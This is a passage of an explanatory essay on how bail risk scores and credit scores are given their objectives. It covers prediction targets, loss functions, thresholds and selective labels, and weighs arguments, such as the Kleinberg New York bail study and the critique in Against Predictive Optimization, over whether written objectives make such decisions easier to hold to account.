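# Accountability for what bail and credit algorithms are built to optimise

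## How a bail or credit score gets its objective

Criminal courts and lenders in the United States both use statistical scores to make decisions about people. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again if a judge releases them before trial. A credit score estimates how likely a borrower is to fall seriously behind on payments. Each score comes from a model, a formula that turns facts on file about a person into a number. Developers fit the model to the records of earlier defendants or borrowers by searching for the formula that makes some chosen quantity as large or as small as possible. That quantity and the rule that turns scores into decisions make up the system's objective. People choose every part of the objective, often in different offices and years apart.

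### The two decisions

Soon after an arrest, a judge holds a short hearing, called the first appearance, and chooses between release on a promise to return, release on conditions such as check-ins or a cash bond, and detention. Because the defendant has not been convicted, the law restricts the reasons for detention. Under the federal test in OpenJurist's *18 USC 3142*, the judge must order detention if, after a hearing, the judge finds that no combination of conditions will reasonably assure the person's appearance in court and the safety of others and the community. The two lawful concerns are therefore flight and danger. The Supreme Court upheld detention for danger in *United States v. Salerno* in 1987. Many states had no explicit rule of that kind, and according to the white paper *Pretrial Preventive Detention* (2020), most of them kept using money bail to manage danger as well as flight.

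State law also varies in how it weighs the two risks. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) cites Arizona and Iowa as states that direct judges to consider both, along with other factors, and New York as one that considered only the risk of non-appearance. The rules are still changing. *Detention by Design* (2026), a survey by the campaign group The Bail Project, counts eleven states that introduced constitutional amendments on bail between 2021 and 2025. Most of these amendments would widen the class of people a judge may detain.

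A lender decides whether to approve an applicant, how much credit to extend and what interest rate to charge. It can use one score for all three decisions. It refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above a cutoff, and gives the riskier of those it accepts a lower limit or a higher rate. A lender has much more legal freedom than a judge. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, points out that government bodies often need a rational basis for their rules, while private firms have no corresponding general duty. A lender may pursue its own commercial interest as long as it doesn't discriminate on forbidden grounds such as race and sex.

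Both kinds of tool are widely used. Petis (2026), of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, lists 23 states besides Hawaii as using pretrial risk assessment. The best-known instrument is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed and provides free. *About the Public Safety Assessment*, published by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the programme that helps courts use the PSA, reports statewide adoption in Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah, use in many other counties and cities, and hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. Adoption has been rising for a decade or more. Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, put the share of Americans living in a jurisdiction with a pretrial tool at 25% in 2017, up from 10% four years earlier. Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues (2025), in *Jurisdictional resource factors influencing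 adoption and implementation of the public safety assessment*, still describe courts as increasingly adopting such tools. The use of credit scores is harder to measure because lenders don't have to publish which models they use. FICO, which produces the most familiar American credit score, has for years advertised that 90% of the country's top lenders use its scores. That figure comes from the vendor, but scoring is widely accepted as the normal way to decide on consumer credit.

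### Fitting a model to past cases

Some decision software applies rules that officials wrote by hand, and some imitates the judgements that officials used to make. Bail and credit scores work from outcomes instead. The developer takes past cases in which the result is known, finds the pattern that best predicts the result, and applies that pattern to new people. The standard method is empirical risk minimisation: choose the model with the smallest average error on past cases. In symbols,

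$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f \in F} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of past cases, and *i* indexes them. *x<sub>i</sub>* is the facts on file about person *i*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* records what that person went on to do, with 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A candidate model *f* turns the facts into a prediction, *f(x<sub>i</sub>)*. The loss function *L* gives the penalty for predicting one thing when another happened. *F* is the set of models the developer is willing to consider. "Arg min" means the member of that set with the smallest value of the expression that follows, and the hat on *f* marks the model chosen this way.

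Suppose a court released ten people last year. Three had missed a hearing in an earlier case, and one of those three missed a hearing again. Of the seven with no earlier miss, one missed a hearing this time. The outcome, *y*, is 1 for the two people who missed a hearing and 0 for the other eight. The only input, *x*, is whether the person had an earlier miss. Fitting the model means finding one prediction for each kind of record so that the average penalty is as low as possible, where the penalty is the square of the gap between prediction and outcome. A model that gives everyone 0.2, the overall rate, has an average penalty of 0.160. A model that gives 1/3 to people with an earlier miss and 1/7 to everyone else has an average penalty of 0.152, the lowest possible for any pair of predictions. The developer keeps that pair, and the next defendant with an earlier miss gets a score of 33%.

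The choices to predict missed hearings, penalise squared errors and learn from these ten people did not follow from the arithmetic, and neither does what a judge should do at 33%. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, argue that each such choice involves a value judgement, whether or not the modeller notices.

### What to predict, from whom, and with what penalty

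The target variable is the recorded outcome used as *y*. The PSA has three, and the *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) defines them in detail. A failure to appear means that a released person missed at least one hearing before the case was disposed of and that the court responded with a warrant, a summons or something similar. A new criminal arrest is any arrest, including a citation or summons, during the release period for an offence that can carry jail or prison. A new violent criminal arrest is one for an offence on the jurisdiction's own list of violent offences. The developers fixed nearly all of these definitions, but the list is local, so two counties can use the same tool with slightly different targets.

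Each of these is a proxy, a measurable substitute for something that no file records. Arrest stands in for crime, and a missed hearing stands in for flight. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) points out that flight is narrower than missing a hearing.

Credit scorecards usually sort past borrowers into "good" and "bad". Bad commonly means a payment 90 or more days late within a fixed window, typically 12 to 24 months. The Basel rules on bank capital also treat a borrower as in default at roughly 90 days. A company that sells a general credit score sets the definition for all its customers, while a lender building a scorecard for its own loans can choose another, such as a payment 60 days late or a debt it has written off. The label doesn't show how much money the lender lost, or whether it made any, so lenders who care about profit have to account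 for it separately.

The choice of loss function looks more technical and can matter as much. For the ten released defendants, replacing the squared gap with the plain gap changes the best model, even though the records and the target stay the same. The best model now gives everyone a score of zero, so it would never flag anybody. Its average penalty is 0.200, against 0.305 for the pair of numbers that was best before. The developer's statisticians normally make this decision, and Laufer and colleagues note that they sometimes pick a loss simply because it is easy to compute with.

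The objective also depends on the training population, the past cases over which the sum runs. The developers of the PSA assembled nine datasets from seven states, the District of Columbia and the federal courts, holding 1,515,051 cases. *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* records that they kept the 746,525 in which the defendant was released at some point. They had little choice, because a person held in jail until trial has no opportunity to skip a hearing, so there is no *y* to learn from. Lenders have the same gap, since an applicant they turned down has no repayment history with them. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. The model learns from people whom earlier judges or loan officers thought worth the risk, and the developer then applies it to all new defendants or applicants.

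Constraints limit which models are allowed in *F*. Legislatures set some of them, such as the ban on using race or sex in credit decisions, and developers set others. The PSA excludes race and gender and, under its scoring manual, juvenile records and anything the defendant says in an interview. Its developers kept nine of 960 candidate factors and converted each one's predictive strength into whole-number points. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) prints the full scheme, so anyone can work out a score by hand.

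| Factor | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and aged 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
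| Prior violent convictions (one or two / three or more) | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed hearings in past two years (one / two or more) | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed hearing longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration (14 days or more) | – | 2 | – |

The totals for missed hearings and new arrests each convert to a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. The violence total produces only a flag, which appears when the total reaches four out of a possible seven points.

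For example, a 21-year-old is arrested for a non-violent offence. He has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed hearing last year. He gets four points towards the missed-hearings score, which convert to a 4, and seven towards the new-arrests score, which convert to a 5. His two points for violence are too few for a flag.

### Where to draw the line

A court or lender turns a score into a decision by using a decision threshold, the level at which it acts by detaining or refusing. A standard method derives this threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the predicted probability of the bad outcome. Let *c<sub>FP</sub>* be the cost of a false positive, acting against someone who would have been fine, and *c<sub>FN</sub>* the cost of a false negative, failing to act against someone for whom the bad outcome happens.

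If the decision-maker acts, the action is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) *c<sub>FP</sub>*. If the decision-maker holds off, the expected cost is *p c<sub>FN</sub>*. Acting is the cheaper course when

$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN}$$

and moving the terms in *p* to one side gives

$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

If acting wrongly has a weight of 1 and wrongly failing to act has a weight of 4, the threshold for acting is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. In the ten-person example, the court would act against the three people scored at 33% and release the seven scored at 14%. Two of the three actions would be mistakes, with a combined weight of 2, and one of the seven releases would be a mistake, with a weight of 4, for a total of 6. Acting against everybody or nobody would give a total of 8. If both kinds of mistake had equal weight, the threshold would rise to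 0.5 and the court would release all ten people, even though the model had not changed.

The formula assumes that the predicted probabilities are accurate, that each type of error does the same harm in every case, that correct decisions do no harm, and that there are only two possible actions. Few courts or lenders meet all of these conditions. Lenders come closest because they can put a dollar figure on both types of error, which judges cannot do. If a good loan earns $500 and a bad one loses $4,500, a lender should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 10%.

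The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the value judgement a threshold implies, and this may be its better use. A threshold of *t* makes sense only if a false negative is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false positive. Green found that the top risk category in some criminal justice tools corresponds to a rearrest rate as low as 3.8%. A court that detained everyone in such a category would be treating one rearrest as about 25 times as bad as one needless detention. Someone might defend that ratio if they knew about it, but Green adds that officials often do not know the probabilities behind the categories they are shown. Imai and colleagues similarly found, in a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, that the recommendations seemed too severe unless a new crime or a missed hearing was considered much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision.

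The cut-off alone does not always show how much worse the court considers one mistake than the other, because a developer can put the same preference into the loss function. If each missed hearing is counted four times during fitting, one score in the example rises from 1/3 to 2/3 and the other from 1/7 to 2/5. A cut-off of 0.5 now selects the same three people that 0.2 did before. Anyone who saw only the 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the court thought the two mistakes equally bad.

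### What happens at each score

The last choice is what action the court should take for each combination of scores. Courts that use the PSA are supposed to draw up a grid, the Release Conditions Matrix, with the score for missed hearings along one side, the score for new arrests along the other, and a level of supervision in each box. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* assigns this job to a local team that usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and pretrial staff. Until the county has used the tool for a while, the team doesn't know what rate of missed hearings or arrests goes with a local score of 3 or 5, so it relies on figures from elsewhere or its members' own judgement for the first grid.

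The grid also determines how much a missed hearing counts relative to an arrest. Earlier tools added the two risks into one raw score, so their developers had fixed that weighting before any court saw the tool. The PSA scores the risks separately, and the local team now sets the weighting when it fills in the grid, though it may not realise it is doing so.

The case of the 21-year-old with scores of 4 and 5 shows how much this matters. The grid in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts him in the fourth of five levels, release with intensive supervision. In the Dane County trial, as Imai and colleagues coded the recommendations, the same scores led to a recommended cash bond of less than $1,000. If he had missed a second hearing in the past two years, his score for missed hearings would rise to 5. The Dane County recommendation would stay the same, but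 New Orleans would move him to the top level, a detention hearing.

The judge can depart from the grid in either place, and can also consider a police affidavit and the lawyers' arguments. In lending, the lender's credit-policy staff usually set the cut-offs, limits and prices, and for many applications nobody looks at the file again before the lender sends its decision.

### Stated and actual objectives

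Because so many people shape the objective, a system's description can easily stop matching the system itself. The stated objective is what the developer or user says the system optimises, while the actual objective is what the fitted model and the decision rule in use favour, whether or not anyone has said so.

The gap need not involve bad faith. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research names three interests that a jurisdiction has before trial: community safety, court appearance, and the principle that liberty is the norm and detention the exception. The PSA's targets stand in for the first two. No target measures the harm of jailing someone who would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble, so the weight given to liberty depends on the grid and the judge. *Responsible Use of the PSA*, from the same organisation, advises that no matrix should recommend detention, but the New Orleans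 grid put a detention hearing in its top level. A lender can unintentionally create a similar gap if it describes its scorecard as a prediction of default but sets cut-offs and prices by expected earnings.

A tool's actual objective can also change after everyone has agreed on the stated one. Green describes how several New Jersey defendants facing gun charges were released and then rearrested. The Attorney General's office then pressed the courts to make the tool recommend detention for every defendant on those charges, even those with the lowest risk scores, and the state soon extended the rule to more offences. These changes required no new data or model.

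## The view that a written objective makes decisions easier to hold to account

A judge who decides bail without a score also has priorities, but nobody can look them up. The judge may sincerely say that only flight risk mattered and still have been harsher on some defendants for another reason. Some scholars think a statistical score should be compared with such a judge. They accept that a model's stated and actual objectives can differ, but argue that the difference is easier to find in a model than in a person. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) make this case at length in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. They discuss discrimination by race or sex, but most of the argument applies to any aim a decision-maker would rather not admit.

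### What an outsider could examine

American discrimination law often depends on motive. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer showed the Supreme Court statistics on race and the death penalty in Georgia. The Court held that he needed proof of discrimination in his own case. Such proof is scarce, because few people who discriminate put it in writing, and people asked to explain their decisions may lie or may not know their own motives. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present. The subjects later denied that the other people had influenced them, however the experimenters asked the question.

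A model leaves more evidence of how a decision was made than human judgement does. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two pieces of software that people often confuse. The "trainer" searches past cases for the best formula, and the "screener" is the resulting formula, which scores new people. Once the developer has chosen the target variable, the available inputs and the training procedure, including the past cases to learn from, the trainer produces the screener mechanically. Anyone looking for an improper aim can concentrate on those choices, and an organisation can keep a record of each one.

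Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell what such a program will do just by reading its code, but they point out that an investigator can run it. The investigator can take a real applicant's file, change one fact and see whether the decision changes, which is impossible with a judge. To check whether a developer has secretly lowered one group's scores or deliberately fitted the model badly, a second team can refit the model from the stored data. If the new model is clearly more accurate, that suggests the developer was not optimising the declared target.

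An investigator can also compare the declared target with how the organisation behaves. Suppose an employer chooses punctual attendance as its target to keep out a particular group, then claims to value attendance most. This is masking, which means choosing a neutral-looking target to pursue an aim that the employer could not admit. Years of performance reviews and promotions may contradict the claim. Without a written target, the investigator would have no definite claim to check against those records.

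The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr make a related argument that a government agency using machine learning has to state its value choices in mathematical form. An official can promise to balance public safety against liberty without saying how much of one is worth how much of the other, but a developer has to set that trade-off when choosing a loss function and a threshold. The trade-off may be split between the loss function and the threshold, as it was in the example of the ten released defendants.

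Kleinberg and colleagues expect the same precision to help with disparate impact, where a rule does unjustified harm to a protected group whatever its author intended. An employer may defend such a rule by showing a business need for it. With a model, the two sides can calculate how much each reduction in the harm would lower performance, and argue about that figure. The results can be surprising. In their simulation of college admissions, giving the model access to race raised the black share of the admitted class from 7% to 19%, with the share of admitted students with weak grades held at 14%. Test scores and school grades predicted college results differently for the two groups, and only the model with access to race could allow for that.

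They also give a formula for tracing a disparity to its source. Take the gap between two groups' averages at four points. *G<sub>1</sub>* is the gap in the outcome that really matters, and *G<sub>2</sub>* is the gap in the recorded outcome that serves as the target. *G<sub>3</sub>* is the gap in the ideal prediction from the facts on file, and *G<sub>4</sub>* is the gap in the scores from the rule that the developer actually fitted. Then

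$$G_4 = G_1 + (G_2 - G_1) + (G_3 - G_2) + (G_4 - G_3)$$

The three brackets show, in order, how much the choice of target, the choice of inputs and the training add to the true gap.

Suppose two groups of released defendants commit new offences equally often, but police arrest 18% of one group and 12% of the other. The true gap in reoffending is 0 points, and choosing arrest as the target adds 6. If the ideal prediction from the facts on file has a gap of 4 points, the choice of inputs subtracts 2. If the fitted model has a gap of 5 points, training adds 1. The gap in the model's scores is therefore 0 + 6 − 2 + 1 = 5 points.

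The sum always holds because the intermediate terms cancel. *G<sub>1</sub>* is the difficult term because stored records contain arrests, and an auditor who finds a 6-point gap in arrests can't tell from them how much comes from offending and how much from policing. The auditor can see which target the developer chose, but not how far that target is from what matters.

Outside researchers can sometimes supply the missing measure. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a commercial score that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Its target was future medical cost, as a substitute for medical need. Less had been spent on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers also had medical records,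 so they could check the target against a more direct measure of illness. When they fitted a model to chronic conditions instead of cost, the share of black patients in the highest-risk group nearly doubled. They didn't have to prove that anyone meant harm, and the remedy was to change the target. In bail, there is no comparable record of offences that the police never detect.

### The New York bail study

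Three of the four people who wrote *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* had already tested what a model with a written target might do for bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a working paper published in a journal the next year, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used New York City arrest records from November 2008 to November 2013. After they dropped cases that never reached a release decision, 758,027 defendants remained. They set aside 203,338 of these for a final check, fitted the model to 443,751 and tested it on the other 110,938. Judges had released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

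New York law told judges to consider only the risk of non-appearance, so the target was a missed court date. The inputs were the defendant's age, current charge and prior record, including earlier missed dates. The model consisted of gradient-boosted decision trees: many small flowcharts added together, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it. The loss function was

$$L = -\big[\,y \log m(x) + (1-y)\log(1-m(x))\,\big]$$

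where *m(x)* is the predicted probability of a missed date. If a defendant misses court, a prediction of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gets a penalty of 2.30. If the defendant turns up, the two penalties swap. The fitting therefore puts no extra weight on either kind of mistake, and that judgement falls to whoever sets the threshold.

The judges and the model disagreed most about the riskiest defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The judges could still have been right. They might think jail so harmful that even a 56% risk is worth taking, or they might have used evidence missing from the data to jail the riskier half of the group.

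The second possibility is the selective labels problem, which the researchers illustrate with gang tattoos. Suppose judges can see that some young defendants have one, know that it signals high risk and always jail those defendants. Outcomes then exist only for young people without tattoos, and a model fitted to them will make young defendants look safer than they are. Testing the model on the same outcomes would show an improvement that would disappear once the court used its predictions to release people.

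To get around this, the researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones. In New York, the choice of judge depends largely on who is sitting that day, so judges working in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week, see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The researchers took the people released by the lenient judges, simulated detaining some of them in order of predicted risk, and counted the missed court dates this would have prevented. Because all these people had been released, the researchers knew whether they had missed court dates, and this step required no guesses about anyone who had stayed in jail.

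The second most lenient fifth of judges detained 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth. All of these extra detentions could have come from the 12% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, but only a third did. These judges had 9.9% fewer missed court dates than the most lenient judges. If they had followed the model's ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction by detaining only 2.8 points more defendants, or a 20.1% reduction by detaining the full 6.6 points more. Across all four stricter fifths, following the model's ranking would have matched the judges' results with about half as many additional people in jail.

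The comparison would mislead if lenient judges were unusually good at spotting dangers that aren't in the data, because the people they released would be safer than they appeared in the data. The researchers checked this by fitting a model only to people the lenient judges had released, then using it to predict outcomes for people stricter judges had released. The predictions closely matched the actual outcomes, which would be unlikely if the lenient judges had such a skill.

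The best-known figures come from a simulation that goes further and uses the model's ranking to decide every case. This releases some people whom the judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from those of similar people whom judges had released. They then tried the most pessimistic assumption available, that the most lenient judges had made no mistakes and that everyone those judges jailed would have missed court. They also repeated the main simulation on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, with either a missed court date or a rearrest as the target.

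| Simulation | Fewer bad outcomes, same number jailed | Fewer people jailed, same number of bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| New York, outcomes filled in from similar people | 24.7% | 41.8% |
| New York, most pessimistic assumption | about 14% | about 18% |
| 40 urban counties | 18.8% | 24.5% |

The pessimistic row is the most persuasive because it shows a large gain even under an assumption that nobody believes. Most of the reduction in missed court dates comes from detaining very risky people whom judges had released, and the researchers could measure that part directly. The county figures are less reliable because those records don't identify the judge, so the researchers could not repeat the comparison of lenient and strict judges. All three rows assume that judges follow the ranking exactly, which they often don't.

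Selective labels still complicate this kind of research. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, treats them as a central problem in testing any system on data that human decisions produced. Ben-Michael and colleagues have developed newer methods and tried them in a criminal justice setting, and D'Amour welcomes these as an improvement on the rules of thumb now in use.

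The New York researchers also fitted a model to the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Jailing people in the order this model implied would have matched the second fifth's reduction in missed dates with 4.7 points of extra detention, instead of the real judges' 6.6. The model had only the file, while the judges could also see the defendant and hear the lawyers. On average, then, whatever influenced the judges beyond the file made their decisions worse. Supporters of written objectives can cite this as a practical harm of hidden reasons, since nobody can say what those influences were.

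The study's abstract refers to a fall in "crime", but a footnote explains that in the New York results the word means a missed court date. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* first reports that the fall in jailing came with no increase in crime, and only later that it came with no increase in missed court dates. Readers can catch the difference because the researchers wrote down their target, which supports the case for written objectives. The example also weakens that case, because even people arguing for precision gave a precise target a looser and more alarming name.

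### What the target leaves out

A model that predicts missed court dates better than judges do may still make worse decisions if the judges were rightly pursuing other goals as well. Kleinberg and colleagues warn of this problem, which they call omitted payoff bias because the target variable leaves out something the decision-maker cares about. They chose to study bail because the law limits judges to a few concerns. In sentencing, judges also consider retribution, deterrence and remorse, which no dataset measures, and the researchers say it would be foolish to claim that a model improves sentencing because it predicts reoffending better.

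The researchers checked for omitted payoffs, meaning goals that judges may have had but the model left out. New York judges, for example, might have been worrying about public safety despite the law. But detaining people by their risk of missing court, with the release rate unchanged, would also have cut rearrests by 11.1% and rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. The model therefore passed this test, but one fitted to those three crimes would have cut them by 57.3%, more than four times as much, while still doing better than the judges on missed court dates.

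Judges might also have been trying to limit racial disparities. Black and Hispanic people made up 88.9% of those the judges jailed and 90.1% of those the model would have jailed, though it had no information about race. When the researchers capped the number of black and Hispanic detainees at the judges' level, they kept almost all of the reduction in missed court dates.

The researchers had no data on defendants' jobs or families, so they drew on a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia to address these factors. It covered 16 judges and 1,920 cases, and a random half of the judges received guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges moved their decisions towards the guidelines. The researchers argue that judges who were already balancing everything correctly would have ignored the guidelines. This is the weakest of the tests, because a judge might follow official guidelines out of deference,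 or for protection if a released defendant goes on to commit a serious crime.

The researchers avoid putting a value on the harm of detention in any of their tests by comparing only cases in which one quantity improves and the other stays the same. This method is sound within its limits, but it treats every detention as equally harmful, even though the model would jail different people from the judges, and some of them would lose more by being jailed. A court would also have to choose how many people to detain overall. It could use the study to see the consequences of each choice, but a person would still have to make it. Opponents of this view doubt that a formula can capture what is at stake.

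### Bad tools and bad construction

Algorithms have looked promising in simulations, but their record in practice is poor. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, concede that many criminal justice tools have been no more accurate than the people they were meant to help, or have made no difference to outcomes. In Kentucky, white and black defendants with the same PSA score had different crime rates, and the difference sometimes favoured one group and sometimes the other. They also accept that secret formulas are hard to reconcile with a defendant's constitutional right to confront an accuser.

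Ludwig and Mullainathan attribute these failures to "shoddy construction". Developers act as though the target were all that mattered and the data were complete, so they overlook omitted payoffs and selective labels. They also give too little thought to the judge, who may know things the model doesn't and needs a way to tell when to overrule it. In this account, regulation is the deeper failure, because nothing stops a badly built tool from reaching a court. Ludwig and Mullainathan still think a faulty model is easier to repair than a faulty judge.

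The claim could easily become impossible to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure on the builder. It is testable only if they say beforehand what a well-built tool would achieve. The New York study comes close to providing such a standard, but it is a simulation. Ludwig and Mullainathan helped develop a tool for New York City, which gives them both relevant experience and a stake in the answer.

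They suggest that developers address omitted payoffs by designing a tool around a model of what the human decision-maker is trying to achieve. But the case for written objectives began from the claim that nobody, including the judge, can reliably find out what a judge is trying to achieve. For bail, a developer can fall back on the short list of aims in the statute, but sentencing has no such list, so it is unclear what building a better tool would involve.

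### Records that outsiders cannot see

The main objection to this view is that outsiders often can't get access to what they would need to inspect. COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, is the usual example. According to *Psychological AI*, American courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants, but its owner has not disclosed the variables or even whether the formula is a simple weighted sum. Ludwig and Mullainathan believe that COMPAS isn't a machine learning tool and rests largely on human judgement, but they can't be sure. *Judging facts, judging norms* reports that the organisations behind automated systems also often don't fully disclose how they select and label the past cases used for training.

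Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that public agencies often lack the staff to build a model, so they buy one from a firm that keeps the details secret to protect its value. They warn that without safeguards, algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect than it is now. They argue that the law should require organisations to store every component of a model, including the training data, and make it available for examination and experiment. They don't regard the cost as prohibitive, and point to the Dodd-Frank Act, which after the 2008 financial crisis required firms to keep records of every transaction in the $400 trillion market for swaps, which are contracts to exchange future payments.

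Kleinberg and colleagues are therefore claiming that models would be easier to hold to account than judges if such a law existed and worked. The law's design would matter a great deal. At a minimum, they want organisations to keep the records for discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over evidence. If the law required only that, a defendant held for three weeks or an applicant refused a credit card would have to sue before seeing the records, and few would have the money or a strong enough reason.

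Their list of records is also incomplete for bail and credit. It covers the target, the inputs and the training procedure, but not the threshold or grid that turns a score into a decision or recommendation. Complete records of the training would not have shown an investigator that New Jersey changed its recommendations for gun charges.

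## The view that these decisions should not be reduced to a prediction target

Kleinberg and colleagues treat a badly chosen target as an error that an investigator can find and a developer can correct. Other scholars think it is a mistake to base these decisions on any prediction target. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues make this case most fully in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) and apply it to both bail and credit.

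### Predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues define "predictive optimisation" as the use of machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, where the prediction is then used to decide what happens to that individual. A college does this if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best predictions. It doesn't have to work out what makes an applicant deserving, because its admission rule is whatever predicts grades best. The term doesn't cover a college that admits everyone above a certain test score, or one that trains a model to copy its admissions officers.

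The researchers read 387 reports, articles and web pages, including news stories and descriptions of modelling contests, and found 47 likely examples. They chose eight for close study because the decisions were serious, the tools were widely used and enough documentation existed. The eight included the pretrial version of COMPAS and Upstart, a lending platform that uses more than 1,600 pieces of data about its customers and says it fully automates 73% of its loans.

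The category has no sharp boundary, and Wang and colleagues say their criticisms apply more strongly the closer a tool comes to the definition. The PSA is a marginal case, since anyone can add up its points by hand and a judge can overrule it. If Ludwig and Mullainathan are right that COMPAS isn't a machine learning tool, it doesn't meet the definition. Even so, most of the criticisms apply to any score that a developer fits to past outcomes.

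### Seven flaws in two tools

Wang and colleagues identify seven flaws, which they trace to the ordinary steps of building and using a model.

| Flaw | COMPAS | Upstart |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | A higher bail amount, set because of a high score, can make reoffending more likely | Different repayment options can change the default rate, which the prediction ignores |
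| The target differs from what matters | Rearrest stands in for crime | The firm does not specify its target, which may be repayment or future salary |
| Past cases differ from new ones | Some of the data behind the scores date from 2004–5 | Repayment records exist only for people who got loans |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A formula using two facts does nearly as well as COMPAS with 137 | The firm gives no assurance of accuracy in a bad economy |
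| Errors fall unevenly on different groups | Black defendants bear more of the wrong high-risk scores | The firm does not show how accurate the model is for each group |
| People cannot easily contest the result | Defendants cannot correct the data about them | Refused applicants get reasons but cannot see the model |
| People adapt to the measure | Defendants can guess the best answers to questions about their attitudes | Taking out store cards can raise a credit score without making anyone better able to repay |

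Better engineering can't remove the uneven errors, because they follow from arithmetic. Suppose a tool scores defendants in two groups of 100 people as high or low risk, and in both groups half of those who score high are rearrested and a tenth of those who score low are. In the first group, 50 people score high and 25 of them are rearrested, along with five of the 50 who score low. In the second, 20 score high and ten of them are rearrested, along with eight of the 80 who score low. Of the people who are never rearrested, the tool wrongly labels 25 of 70 (36%) as high risk in the first group and ten of 82 (12%) in the second. Whenever the groups' rearrest rates differ, a score that means the same thing for both will produce a gap of this kind unless it predicts perfectly.

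A tool trained on a large dataset may still not suit the place that uses it. Wang and colleagues report that some jurisdictions using the PSA have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending found in the data behind it. Courts there can therefore jail too many people by relying on a risk category that justified detention in the original data.

The evidence is much stronger for bail than for credit. Wang and colleagues claim concrete evidence of six of the seven flaws for COMPAS but only one for Upstart, the difficulty of prediction. They attribute such gaps partly to companies' secrecy and partly to a lack of published research. A company's secrecy is a good reason to demand its records, but it is not evidence that the company's model is flawed.

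### Why the developer should have to prove the case

Developers sell these tools as accurate, fair and efficient, and Wang and colleagues argue that the public has accepted them on that basis. A tool that lacks these qualities therefore loses its claim to legitimacy, whatever else legitimacy requires. Since the flaws come from steps every developer takes, new tools will probably have them too.

Fixing the problems with predictive tools tends to remove what made them attractive. To learn how different bail conditions affect behaviour, a court would need local data and perhaps years of experiments, so it could no longer buy a finished tool and use it immediately. A proper appeals process needs staff, and paying them uses money that the tool was supposed to save.

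Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that the developer and the institution using a tool must justify it before anyone relies on it. They supply 27 questions for this and would stop any project whose developers can't answer them satisfactorily. At present, campaigners and researchers have to show harm one tool at a time. Shifting this burden is also practical because the developer holds most of the records needed to answer the questions.

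Bail algorithms would need stronger justification than credit algorithms. Wang and colleagues demand more justification when a government makes the decision, when the person can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. All four conditions apply to a defendant facing jail, while a refused borrower can often try another lender. Their sample of eight prominent tools supports asking for proof, but it can't show how often a careful developer could provide it.

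In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) suggest a milder version of this approach. They observe that ethics checklists often ask whether a team has done everything necessary before release, which assumes the system will be released. They would first ask whether the decision can be turned into a prediction problem at all. For bail, that means asking whether rearrest tracks reoffending closely enough, because a developer who doesn't know this can't tell whether the model is fair.

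### Values with no common unit

Some objections would remain even if every prediction were perfect. A loss function gives each result a number, so any two results must be equally bad or one must be worse. Kloumann and Tygert (2020) argue in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* that people's values often can't be put in a single order like this.

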